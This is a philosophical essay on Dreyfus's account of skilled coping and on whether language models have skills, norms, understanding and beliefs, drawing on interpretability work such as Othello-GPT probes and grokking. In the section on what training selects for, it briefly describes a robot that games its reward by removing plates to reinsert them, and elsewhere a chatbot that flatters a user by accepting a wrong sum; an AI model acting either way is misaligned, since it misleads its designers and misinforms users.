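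Dreyfus often turned to chess, since few activities look more like pure thought. He wrote that excellent players can move every five to ten seconds, or faster, without serious loss of quality, and that at this speed they must rely almost entirely on intuition. He also repeated an estimate that a master can tell apart about 50,000 types of position. *Intelligence without representation* cites no experiment for the claim about speed. Testing it would require comparing the quality of the same players' moves in fast and slow games. Counting wins would not be enough, because the opponent also has to hurry in a fast game.

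Even if the claim is true, it shows less about concepts than Dreyfus supposed. A player with five seconds cannot compare many continuations, but she may still see at a glance that her opponent's king is badly defended, and attack it. In Dreyfus's own account of learning, beginners come to recognise a weakened king's side from examples, and coaches give them maxims about attacking it. An expert who spots one instantly may have stopped using the concept or become very quick at applying it, and her speed doesn't show which.

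Dreyfus also reported hearing a grandmaster say that under extreme time pressure his arm sometimes made a move before he had taken in the position. We can't tell from one man's memory of a few hurried moments how good those moves were or what in his brain selected them.

Sport provides better evidence that attention can harm skilled action. The baseball player Chuck Knoblauch was notorious for struggling with routine throws, and Dreyfus and McDowell both discussed his case. McDowell argued that a player in this state treats each small movement in a throw as a separate action to perform. Dreyfus found this convincing, but it only explains why a player should not attend to his elbow, not why he should not attend to the throw. Dreyfus maintained that milder self-monitoring also does damage, and that even noticing that things are going well can end a good run.

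Gehrman and Schwenkler, who defend Dreyfus, describe absorption differently. In one of their examples, a driver watches the road on Monday, changes gear smoothly and chuckles when she times a yellow light just right. On Tuesday she argues with her spouse by text message, grinds the gears and arrives at work having forgotten an appointment across town. She drives skillfully on the day she pays attention to driving. They also describe a lecturer who watches how the class is reacting while she talks. If these are good examples of absorbed coping, then being absorbed in an activity is a way of attending to it, and the only thing the expert doesn't attend to is herself.

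Both examples are imaginary, and people's memories of their best performances are a poor guide to what they were attending to. Researchers would need experiments to find out which kinds of attention help and which get in the way. They could ask experts to attend to the target, to their own wrists or to something unrelated, and measure their performance each time. But no result would refute Searle or McDowell outright, because Searle allows for intentions the agent is unaware of, and McDowell does not say that people watch themselves act.

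### Facts and definitions

*Representation and deliberate action* (2000) says that what a representation is depends on the level at which someone claims to find it, which helps to sort out these disagreements. Searle and Dreyfus agree that the tennis player has no representation of the perfect stroke if a representation is something he is conscious of, and that he has one if it is anything with conditions of satisfaction. They could still disagree about the factual question of whether some state of his brain specifies where the stroke should end up and steers his arm towards it.

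Dreyfus thought the neuroscientist Walter Freeman had shown how the brain could manage without such a state. Dreyfus explains the problem by comparing coping to the game in which one player searches for something and another calls out "hot" or "cold". The caller has to know where the thing is, but in coping nobody seems to know.

According to Freeman's theory of how animals such as rabbits learn, the connections between a rabbit's neurons change when it succeeds or fails in a situation. The next time it is in a similar situation, these connections make some patterns of brain activity easier to reach than others, like valleys in a landscape. The animal's movements take its brain towards the bottom of the nearest valley. The slope determines the direction at each moment, so nothing has to represent where the bottom is. Dreyfus compares this to a river, which flows downhill without having the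 lowest point as its goal.

Dreyfus grants that such a valley is a representation "only in the very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action based on it. On Millikan's theory, which explains content by function, this could be enough for a representation in the full sense. If the player's brain has kept this valley because strokes that ended there tended to win points, then the valley has the function of bringing about strokes like those, and it can fail to do so. The river, by contrast, did not come to follow its course because that course had worked out well before. So even if Freeman's theory is correct and also holds for tennis players, which Dreyfus only presumes, it does not settle whether skilled action involves representations, because that also depends on what makes something a representation.

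Part of Dreyfus's dispute with McDowell is also about words. Suppose a woman and a cat each slip through a gap in a fence, and whatever guides her body also guides the cat's. Afterwards she can say that she went through a gap, and why, while the cat cannot. Dreyfus could accept all this, and he and McDowell would then disagree only about whether to say that her movement involved her concepts.

In many cases, though, what people understand changes what they are drawn to do. The woman might stop short, without pausing to think, because she sees that the gap leads into someone's garden. Kelly's example of French francs also suggests this, although he uses it to defend phenomenology. When he first saw francs they looked worthless to him, even though he knew the exchange rate was 5.5 to the dollar. They came to look valuable only after he had used them to buy crêpes and wine, so Dreyfus is right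 that practice gives people something that knowledge alone does not. But Kelly was practising buying things, and someone with no idea of what buying is could not have learned to see a banknote as he did.

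## Whether trained networks have skills, norms and understanding

Dreyfus developed much of his account of skill while arguing about computers. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls that students from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory told him at his lectures in the 1960s that they were succeeding where philosophers had failed for 2,000 years. He thought they were repeating the philosophers' mistakes. He had a more favorable view of neural networks, which he believed share some of the structure of human skill. Since language models are neural networks, they might have skills too. But skilled action can go wrong, and it is not obvious that a network can make a mistake by any standard of its own.

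### Rules, facts and relevance

Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace AI back to two opposed visions from the early 1950s in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. Some pioneers wanted computers to manipulate symbols that stood for facts about the world, and others wanted them to model the brain. Researchers who worked with symbols dominated the field when Hubert Dreyfus began to criticise it.

Marvin Minsky, who ran the MIT laboratory, expected a computer to acquire common sense once it had a few million facts about objects and their uses. Dreyfus thought the real difficulty was knowing which facts mattered in a given situation. One version of this difficulty is the frame problem, which is how a program should determine which of its stored facts to update when something changes. A teacher who opens a classroom window does not check whether the writing on the blackboard has changed, but a program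 that works from a list of facts needs some way to skip the facts that the window doesn't affect.

Minsky proposed sorting the facts into "frames", descriptions of what is normally relevant in typical situations such as a birthday party. Dreyfus objected that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. If it needed a second frame for that, it would need a third to determine when to use the second, and so on without end. Researchers avoided the problem by building "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which they decided beforehand what could matter. According to Dreyfus, nobody managed to extend these to everyday life.

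The regress is a good objection to a program that can find relevant facts only by consulting more facts. Dreyfus thought people don't find relevant facts this way. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past races, but if she hears that it is allergic to goldenrod, she can see that this might matter too.

Language models also work without frames. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that components called attention heads calculate, for each token, how much information to copy from each earlier one. If "water", "mud" and "fish" come before "bank", the heads can copy information from those words, and the network then processes "bank" as meaning a riverbank. Training adjusted the weights until the heads picked out words that helped with prediction, without anyone writing a rule that fish are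 relevant to banks.

A chatbot that reads about the horse's allergy and the goldenrod flowering beside the track will normally point out that the horse may run badly. In 1983 Fodor wrote that nobody had any idea how to program a computer to draw on everything it believes to answer a single question. That claim is hard to maintain now, though models' success is uneven. An experienced gambler would remember the goldenrod however the question was worded, but superficial changes to the wording of a task can make a model's performance collapse, as Millière and Buckner note.

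### What networks share with skilled people

Dreyfus used simple neural networks to show how experience could shape a skill without leaving stored memories. A trainer gives the network an input and modifies its connections until it produces the right output. Similar inputs then lead to similar outputs. In more sophisticated networks, the output also depends on the state left by earlier inputs, a state Dreyfus compared to the expectations an expert brings to a situation. Similarly, a language model's activations from earlier text affect how it continues the text.

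Merleau-Ponty used the term "intentional arc" for a loop between skill and perception. As someone learns her way around a city, its streets begin to look different to her, so she responds to them differently, and the results refine her skill. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996), Dreyfus wrote that the theory of neural networks supported this account, but still had "a long way to go" before it could instantiate such an arc. A language model in ordinary use lacks part of the loop, because conversations don't change its weights. An agent may do better next time by reading its notes about what went wrong, but this is more like a beginner consulting her instructions than an expert who has come to see the situation differently.

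Language models can reproduce some passages from their training text word for word, as Millière and Buckner report. This counts against another part of Dreyfus's comparison, his claim that a network could not retrieve specific memories because each experience only changes the strength of its connections. Beckmann and Queloz describe how connections can store a particular fact. In a simplified case, one unit responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, another stands for being in San Francisco, and a large weight between them makes the first activate the second. Real networks usually spread such information over many units, but the principle is the same. So a network that learns only by adjusting its connections can still end up with something that looks much like a stored fact.

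### Bodies and needs

Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, and a network can learn human skills only if it responds to the same resemblances as people do. Dreyfus thought that people generalise alike because they have similar bodies: their brains are built alike, they meet things in a similar order (a child first learns about what is within reach), and similar things satisfy them. A network with no front or back, and no emotional response to failure, would lack this basis for generalising. He thought the odds were "overwhelming" against its learning to classify situations as people do.

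This was too pessimistic. In 2024 a team at the AI company Anthropic searched its language model Claude 3 Sonnet for "features", patterns of activation that respond to a particular thing or property. Beckmann and Queloz report that the team found one for transit infrastructure, which responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. Another team found a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages and to the colon in ":)". Networks can probably group things this way because they learn from text and photographs made by people with bodies. A network can learn to group ferries with tunnels without travelling, because people write about them in similar ways. Human bodies may therefore still shape how networks generalise.

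Dreyfus also discussed machines designed to act without a detailed inner model of the world. Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT that constantly read their sensors but responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings, as Dreyfus thought ants do. Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. When a block came close enough, a rule made Pengi kick it. Neither Pengi nor Brooks's robots learned from experience what was relevant.

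Brooks then worked with Dennett on Cog, a humanoid robot. According to Dreyfus, Cog ended up in a museum without achieving any of its goals, and Dennett told him that the project had made progress but was short of graduate students. Dreyfus was unconvinced, and quoted his brother's joke that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. He thought Brooks and Dennett had assumed that human intelligence was insect intelligence with more added.

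Developers now often train a single network to take in camera images and a written instruction and produce the next movement of a robot's arm. The network learns partly from recordings of people operating robots. If such a robot picks up an unfamiliar cup by the handle, it is responding to something its programmers did not specify. Dreyfus's complaint that machines respond only to fixed features therefore applies less to the robots of 2025 and 2026 that work this way.

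But he also thought that things matter to people because of their needs, pleasures, pains and culture. A programmer would therefore have to include "a model of a body very much like ours", and he thought there was no chance of that. A robot can hand someone a cup without being thirsty, and its lack of thirst need not make it clumsier. Whether it lacks anything important depends on whether dropping the cup would be a failure for the robot itself, or only for the person who wanted a drink.

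### When a departure is a mistake

If someone sets a thermostat to 40 degrees by accident, it will work towards 40 as steadily as it would towards 20. Only the person has made a mistake, because a set point is just a value that a process returns to, and nothing in the device makes one value better than another. Similarly, in Freeman's model of the brain, activity tends to move towards the bottom of a valley, but this tendency alone doesn't make it wrong for the activity to stop halfway.

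The same difficulty arises for a network that learns from examples. Suppose a designer trains one to sort photographs of ripe and unripe tomatoes, and all the ripe ones happen to be on a wooden table. The network then classifies a green tomato on a wooden table as ripe. The designer says that it has failed to generalise, but as Dreyfus points out, we could equally say that it was sorting by a different similarity all along and has made no mistake. He adds that in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, the researcher decides what counts as success, whereas for an agent in the world, success depends on what satisfies the agent.

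### What training selects for

On Millikan's theory, the hen's food call has its function because of what earlier calls did. Training can give parts of a network functions in a similar way. In pretraining, a loss function scores the network's predictions. If the network gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, the usual loss is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training reduces this loss, so a feature that helps reduce it tends to survive, and so acquires the function of doing whatever helped.

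Beckmann and Queloz cite Mollo and Millière for this argument and apply it to a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is present. When the Anthropic team set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. If the feature has the function of tracking the bridge, it was in error, since nobody had mentioned a bridge. Similarly, someone who presses on her eyeball may see light that isn't there. In both cases, the standard for error comes from how the system developed, and would still apply if no observer cared about the result.

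The standard that training sets can also differ from what the designer wants. Suppose the designer rewards a robot for each plate it puts in a dishwasher, and the robot learns to take plates out so that it can put them back. The designer will be disappointed, but the robot is doing exactly what training selected for.

Training does not necessarily reward truth. Pretraining favours accurate predictions of what people wrote, so if most of them wrote that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a network does well by predicting that claim, even though it is false. When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, the raters may prefer a pleasant falsehood. Developers can also reward answers that a program has checked and found correct, such as the results of calculations. Features that survive this training would have functions more closely tied to getting the answer right.

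The history of training does not settle the tomato case either, because sorting by ripeness and sorting by table would have earned the same score. More varied photographs would distinguish the two, but no finite collection could distinguish ripeness from everything that might go with it. According to Kiverstein and Rietveld, the philosophers Hutto and Satne doubt that theories based on learning and natural selection have explained how mental states can be true or false at all. Animals raise the same problem. Philosophers have long argued about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has mistaken it for a fly or has correctly detected something small, dark and moving. Training can still make some outcomes failures by a standard that no user chose, even if the exact standard remains vague.

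### Staying alive

Kiverstein and Rietveld use an example from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll to explain how surroundings can be significant to an animal. A tick hangs from a branch until it smells butyric acid, which is found on the skin of mammals. It then drops, runs about until it finds warm skin, and burrows in. Smell, touch and warmth matter to the tick because its way of life depends on them. If it drops and misses the mammal, it may starve, which is bad for the tick whatever anyone else thinks. At the most basic level, Kiverstein and Rietveld say, an animal's concerns relate to its drive to maintain itself.

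A language model does not depend on its answers in this way. Its weights are numbers in a file, and a bad answer does not damage the file. A robot that returns to its charger when its battery is low is a little more like the tick. But if the robot runs out of power, someone can recharge it later and it will work as before, whereas a starved tick cannot be revived. If an agent had to earn money to pay for the computers it ran on, its mistakes could end its existence, but only because someone else would switch it off.

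Self-maintenance is not enough for a norm, however. A hurricane keeps itself going by drawing heat from warm water, and nobody thinks it makes a mistake when it moves over land. Living things also adjust what they do to find what they need, but survival still does not explain most of the standards people follow. A tennis player who hits the ball into the net makes a mistake that does not threaten their survival. Kiverstein and Rietveld accept that animals care about more than survival, and that many human concerns come from shared projects and customs. They also say that questions of truth matter only in human life. So even if a language model had to keep itself alive, that alone would not make its false sentences mistakes.

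### Giving and withdrawing reasons

Robert Brandom looks for the source of norms in social practice. A parrot could learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as a child does, but it doesn't treat its squawk as a reason to say that the thing is coloured, or not to say that it is green. In Brandom's view, someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment that other people can challenge, and she must then defend it or take it back.

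Some philosophers hold that using a concept requires only that other people can assess the use as correct or incorrect. Beckmann and Queloz, who mention this view, think language models plausibly meet the condition both in training and in use. But a parrot meets it too, since its owner can tell it that it is wrong. The condition therefore doesn't distinguish what the parrot itself treats as a mistake from what only its owner does.

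Unlike the parrot, a chatbot can point out the conflict if a user says that a ball is red all over and later that it is green all over. It can also give reasons for its answers, and withdraw an answer when someone objects. These abilities bear on a problem that Kiverstein and Rietveld describe for theories like Brandom's, on which creatures get their beliefs and intentions only from taking part in a shared practice. The problem is that it is hard to see how such creatures could begin to conform to the practice. Training on human text at least shows how a newcomer could learn to conform without already understanding the practice, though it doesn't explain how people started it.

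Whether a user's correction supplies a norm depends on how the chatbot responds to it. Suppose the chatbot says that seven times eight is 56, the user insists on 54, and the chatbot apologises and agrees. The user has changed its answer without correcting it, since 56 was right. To be answerable to reasons, the chatbot would have to accept good objections, reject bad ones, and revise its other statements to match. A chatbot that did this reliably would meet much of Brandom's requirement.

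A chatbot would still be an odd participant. If it keeps no record of a conversation, it can't be held to its commitments in the next one. Other people also bear most of the consequences of what it says. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund, the customer will expect the shop to pay. A human spokesman also speaks for his employer, but he can lose his own reputation if he lies.

### Having something at stake

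The philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that getting something right requires a commitment to the standards involved. A chess player who sees a rook that seems to have moved diagonally will stop the game and check whether someone knocked the board. If rooks kept moving diagonally and nobody could explain it, she would have to give up the idea that she was playing chess. She can discover mistakes because she insists that moves follow the rules.

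In *Coping with Intentionality*, Rouse similarly interprets Dreyfus's view as requiring "a being to whom the situation and its outcome matter". A softball player getting ready to catch a ball notices the runner at third base but barely notices a louder brawl in the stands, because what stands out to her depends on what she has at stake. She has more at stake than the result of one play. Rouse says that people cope as teachers, parents or citizens, and that what matters to them is being able to go on living in these ways.

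Dreyfus thought learners need this involvement to become experts. A competent driver who takes a bend too fast is shaken if the car starts to skid, and a chess player feels her mistakes in the pit of her stomach. He thought those who remain detached stop improving. It is doubtful that performing well requires such involvement, since networks have learned to play games and write fluently without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything when they failed. But Dreyfus might still be right that involvement is what makes a failure matter to whoever fails.

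A reward in reinforcement learning is a number that the training software uses to adjust a network's weights, and on its own it does not make winning matter to the network. If the developers reversed its sign, the same procedure would train the network to lose a game just as effectively. Evolution and brain chemistry also determine what people enjoy, and a drug could make a tennis player enjoy losing. But she would still have friends, a career and plans that her new taste would interfere with, and she might ask a doctor for help. Winning had mattered to her partly because it was connected to these other concerns.

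Some current AI systems resemble Haugeland's chess player more than others. A network that outputs only chess moves cannot stop the game when a rook moves diagonally, because it always produces another move. A chatbot can refuse to continue until someone explains the rook's move. But a commitment to the rules should survive at least some changes of instruction. If a different prompt would make the same model accept diagonal rook moves and defend them just as firmly, it is hard to see how the rules of chess could matter to it.

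To ask whether a network can make a mistake "for itself" is to ask both whether it can fail by a standard that no observer invented and whether the failure matters to it. An irregular heartbeat is a malfunction by a standard that no doctor invented, but it matters to the patient, not to the heart. Training can give a network standards of this kind through a loss function, a reward, or user corrections that developers use in further training. None of these is enough to make the outcome matter to the network as it matters to a patient. A person may take back a false claim because she cares about being right, but a network's training history does not show that it has any such concern.

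### Coping without feeling

Dreyfus and Kelly define a solicitation by the experience of feeling drawn to act, so a machine that feels nothing cannot respond to one in their sense, however well it moves. Dreyfus made the same criticism of the program Pengi, whose programmers had not tried to reproduce that experience.

Other accounts of coping put less weight on feeling. For Rouse, coping has to be directed at a situation in a particular way, as when someone reaches for a cup as a thing to sip from, and it has to be able to succeed or fail. It also has to involve things that are actually there. Someone can think about a basketball that isn't there, but can only pretend to dribble it. A robot arm could meet these conditions, since it reaches for actual cups and sometimes misses them. Rouse also requires that the outcome matter to the one coping, and it is much less clear that it matters to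 the robot.

Kiverstein and Rietveld define skilled intentionality as an individual's selective openness and responsiveness to affordances, and they find it throughout the animal kingdom. A robot that picks out the handle of an unfamiliar cup has some of this responsiveness. But Kiverstein and Rietveld apply the idea to the experience of people and animals, and they explain it by what an animal cares about. An unconscious robot could therefore cope in something like their sense or Rouse's only if it could have concerns without feelings. That is possible if concerns are patterns in what a system pursues and protects, but not if they have to be felt.

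If engineers found the same valleys in a robot's network as Freeman found in rabbits, philosophers could still disagree about whether the robot was coping. Wheeler, in *Naturalizing Dasein and other (Alleged) Heresies*, distinguishes understanding what makes something the thing it is from understanding what causes make it possible. For example, we can know how ink sticks to paper without knowing what makes a mark a signature. Similarly, networks may help explain how brains make coping possible, which is why Dreyfus valued them, without explaining what makes something coping.

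### Understanding as mastery and as explanation

People often say that someone understands something if she can handle it well. By this standard, she understands Othello if she can play it competently, even in unfamiliar positions. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

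Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on written records of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. As Beckmann and Queloz describe, it learned to predict legal moves, even in games that began with an opening left out of its training, which a quarter of all possible games share. So it had mastered at least the rules about where a disc may go, though this is a smaller achievement than playing well.

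Researchers need careful tests because a model can succeed for the wrong reasons. Millière and Buckner point out that the test questions may have been in its training data, or it may rely on a clue that only happens to accompany the right answer. A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They describe an experiment that avoids some of these problems, in which researchers trained models only on text where subjects stood next to their verbs. The models still chose the right verb form when many words separated the two, which is good evidence of a general grasp of subject-verb agreement. If understanding is practical mastery, current models understand a good deal of grammar, but they understand less in areas where a slight rewording makes them fail.

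Other philosophers think that understanding something means grasping why it is so. Someone who understands why a suspension bridge stays up can work out what would happen if a cable snapped. A chatbot can give a good explanation of suspension bridges, but it may be repeating one from its training text. A better test would be to describe an unusual bridge to the chatbot, remove a part and see whether the chatbot's predictions change as they should. If it passed many tests like this, we could reasonably say that it grasped the explanation in the sense of being able to use it. Such tests would not satisfy someone who thinks that grasping an explanation includes a conscious experience of seeing how things fit together, because they cannot show whether the chatbot has that experience.

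### Understanding as internal organisation

Beckmann and Queloz look for understanding in how a network connects information internally, and they distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different ways the same thing can appear, as it does with the bridge feature. It has "state-of-the-world understanding" if it also connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. At the highest level, "principled understanding", it has found a rule that unifies many facts.

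Othello-GPT is their main example of keeping track of changes. A single move can flip discs across the board, so who played on each square doesn't determine where the black discs are. Li and colleagues used probes to look for a record of the board in the network's activations. Linear probes, which compare a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, did badly, but more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

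A sceptic can reply that a probe may find information which the network itself does not represent. Beckmann and Queloz consider a climate model, which may have no variable for a jet stream. A classifier could still find one in the simulated winds, but nobody would conclude that the model understood jet streams. They answer that Othello-GPT uses its record of the board. When researchers altered the record, for example by changing the colour of a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one.

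This is good evidence that the record is more than a product of the probe. But it doesn't fully answer the comparison with a climate model. If a scientist altered the winds that make up a simulated jet stream, the climate model's later weather would change too. So either the climate model has some understanding of jet streams, or using an accurate internal model of something is not enough to understand it. The second seems more natural. Beckmann and Queloz could say that Othello-GPT learned to organise its information, whereas scientists built the climate model's equations into it. But then understanding would depend on how the network came to be organised, as well as on how it is organised now.

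They also argue that the network's layout resembles the board, because when they plotted the directions the probes had found for the 64 squares, neighbouring squares were close together. This is weaker evidence, because they did not test whether the network uses this arrangement, and Li and colleagues had found a fainter version of it even in a comparison where the probes could not have been reading the network. A more informative result is that the predictions of an Othello-GPT trained on championship games depended on squares far from the next move, while a version trained on random games relied mostly on the squares that made the move legal. The championship version seems to have learned something of how experts view the whole board.

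The evidence for principled understanding includes "grokking", in which a network that has apparently spent a long time just memorising its examples abruptly begins to do well on examples it has never seen. The network usually becomes simpler inside at the same time, as if a pupil had stopped memorising sums and noticed the rule for adding. These changes are difficult to explain if networks only store examples.

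A network that learns such a rule may still keep its other methods. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the same model can use general principles, memorised text and rough shortcuts side by side. A pupil who has learned to carry digits rarely goes back to guessing sums from how they look, so a teacher who has seen her get nine right can be fairly confident about the tenth. Nine right answers from a language model are weaker evidence, because a different mechanism may produce the tenth.

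## When an internal state of a language model counts as a belief

According to representationalism, Maria believes there is milk in the fridge only if she has an internal state that has that content and functions as a belief. Nobody can yet look inside her head for such a state, but language models are much easier to examine. Researchers who have a model's weights can record every activation, change any of them, and rerun the network from the same starting point. So if representationalism is right, they may be able to find out what a language model believes more directly than what a person believes.

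To tell whether a language model's internal state is a belief, we first need to know what makes a state a representation of anything. Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from philosophers' theories of representation. The state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, play a part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and owe its role to a process of selection. They argue that language models have states that meet each condition. This would not show that the models have beliefs, because a desire, such as wanting white coffee, is also a representation.

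### What a probe can show

Smoke carries information about fire because a fire is more likely where there is smoke. Fred Dretske's standard is stricter. He held that smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if, under the right background conditions, a fire is certain given the smoke. Researchers look for information in a network with a probe. They run many inputs through the network, record the activations and label each input for the property they are studying. Then they train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone. If it predicts well on new inputs, the activations carry information about that property.

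Othello-GPT is the best-known case. Its input is a list such as "F5 D6 C3", which gives the squares in the order the players filled them but not the colours of the discs. Yet Li and colleagues' best probe classified almost every square correctly from the model's activations.

This does not show that the network itself keeps track of the board. The moves and the rules together determine where every disc is, so if the network only stored the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and work out the position. The linear probes that later worked on Othello-GPT reduce this worry, because they are too simple to apply the rules of the game. But the network might still not use the record of the board that they found.

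To find out, researchers have to change the network's activations. Suppose a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square. Black may play in the empty square because this would trap the white disc. The researchers use the probe to find the pattern of activation that stands for the white disc and replace it with the pattern for a black one. They alter nothing else and let the remaining layers run. If the network relies on this record, it should now give the move a low probability, since the row no longer contains anything to trap. Othello-GPT responded in this way, even on boards that no legal game could produce, so it can't simply have been repeating what came next in a similar game.

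Interventions have also worked on models of ordinary language. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Other researchers have traced whole chains of internal states through Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goldstein and Levinstein report that these researchers found that the model answers some questions by combining separately stored facts, and that the same core features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese. The evidence for the first two conditions is therefore good, at least for the properties researchers have tested in this way.

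### Reasoning, structure and selection

Fodor thought that a representation must also have the right sort of effects. Suppose milk in the fridge put Maria into a state that only made her sneeze. The state would carry information about the milk and affect her behaviour, but it would not help her think about milk.

Some networks have internal states that change much as a reasoner's opinions should. Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences of symbols generated by a process with hidden states. An ideal reasoner who saw only the symbols would calculate the probability of each hidden state and revise it after every new symbol. The researchers found these same probabilities in the networks' activations, arranged in the geometric pattern that theory predicted.

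The evidence from large models is more mixed. Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about an object made from thick cloth and a stick, and asked whether it was a mop. Like people, GPT-4 gave more weight to the object's structure and how someone used it than to why it was made. But its answers alone can't show what reasoning produced them, and Musker and Pavlick are cautious about this. Other results are less favourable. A person who learns that Paul is Maria's dentist has also learned who Maria's dentist is, but a language model that learns from its training text that A is B often fails to learn that B is A. Even Othello-GPT may choose its next move using thousands of narrow rules for particular arrangements of discs, rather than a few general ones.

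A map represents a country partly because the distances between points on the map mirror distances on the ground. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict places' locations from a model's activations as it processed their names. The predicted locations of places left out of the probes' training formed a recognisable map of the world. Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3 on directions using grids of zeros with a single 1. After examples that used only northerly and easterly directions, it could also identify when the 1 was to the south or west. Similarly, examples that paired shades of red with the numbers a screen uses to display them helped GPT-3 predict the numbers for shades of blue.

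Structure alone doesn't determine what a state is about, because a map of one island would work equally well for another of the same shape. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this and think a full theory would need other conditions. One candidate is selection, since training can give functions to a network's features, as evolution does to an organism's traits. Genes mutate at random, while training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces error. On Millikan's theory this difference doesn't matter, because a feature's function depends on why it persisted, not on how it first arose.

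Goldstein and Levinstein point out that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some degree. They think language models meet them to a much higher degree, which is fair for the conditions about information and causal influence. It is less clear how far the models' states take part in anything like ordinary reasoning, and this varies from task to task.

### The Chinese room

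In 1980 Searle argued that running a program could never be enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back symbols that form excellent answers. Searle says the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, and still doesn't understand Chinese.

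Many critics reply that the man is one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

We can draw a better reply from Othello-GPT, at least about representation. Suppose the man does all of the model's calculations on paper. He receives "F5 D6 C3" and passes back a legal move. He doesn't need to know that he is playing a game, but his figures will include a record of the board. If someone secretly changes the part for one disc, his next move will tend to fit the altered board. The same would be true if he did the calculations in his head. So the man's ignorance does not show that the process lacks representations. Whether it has them depends on what kind of rules he is following,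 which Searle does not specify. If the rulebook were just a list of every possible conversation, like the table in Block's machine, an investigator would find no such record.

Searle could accept all this and still deny that the record means anything to anyone, because he thinks a state has content only if its owner could become conscious of it. Anyone who accepts that condition needs to know whether a language model could be conscious, which probes can't determine. A representationalist like Fodor, who explains content by causes and effects, has no reason to accept the condition.

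### Words without the world

Critics also object that a model trained only on text has never encountered the things its words are about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict two people's replies so well that it can impersonate one of them. Then the other person invents a catapult and wants to talk about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail in this conversation, because it has never connected any words to objects on the islands.

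Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a representation can be connected to its object indirectly. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Language models learn about cats from text, and cats caused people to write much of that text. People also rely on indirect connections. Most of them know about Julius Caesar only from what others have said or written. A critic can answer that those people learned their first words by dealing with things around them. But that doesn't show that everyone must begin this way. A capable octopus might form hypotheses about what produces the signals, as scientists do about particles they can't see. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure, though, whether the octopus could represent a catapult.

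The objection also applies to fewer and fewer systems. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini process images together with text, and some language models control robots. Searle had already considered adding a camera to his room, and said it would only give the man more symbols to sort. But a person's brain also receives only electrical signals from the eyes. If those signals can help a brain represent a cat, it is hard to see why a camera's output could never do the same for a network. Lack of sensory contact is a reason to doubt that a text-only model represents how a mango tastes, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it represents which city is the capital of France.

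### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together according to how often people combine them, without regard to what the words mean. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so on this view it doesn't need to represent anything else.

The best way for a model to predict the next token may be to represent something other than the next token. Othello-GPT's training rewarded only the prediction of moves, but the model learned to keep track of the board because this helped it predict them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to evolution, which favours creatures that leave more descendants but has still produced people who keep track of many truths.

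Grokking, the shift from memorised examples to a general rule, counts against the related suspicion that language models only repeat what they have memorised. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers as on a clock, where nine plus five is two, and then worked out the rule it had learned. The network treated each number *a* as an angle of 2π*a*/*p*, where *p* is the number of hours on the clock. Turning by the angle for *a* and then by the angle for *b* leads to the position for their sum, even if the hand passes the top of the clock. After learning this rule, the network lost the parts that had stored individual answers.

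These results show that training on prediction can produce more than parroting, though not that it always does. A narrower version of the objection still applies. A model that predicts the familiar falsehood about the Great Wall of China might represent what people would say without representing whether it is true.

### From a representation to a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein try to say what a model would need in order to represent a sentence as true, as a believer does. They look inside the network because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work well for language models. An economist can find out whether Maria thinks rain is more likely than snow by letting her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't spend the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

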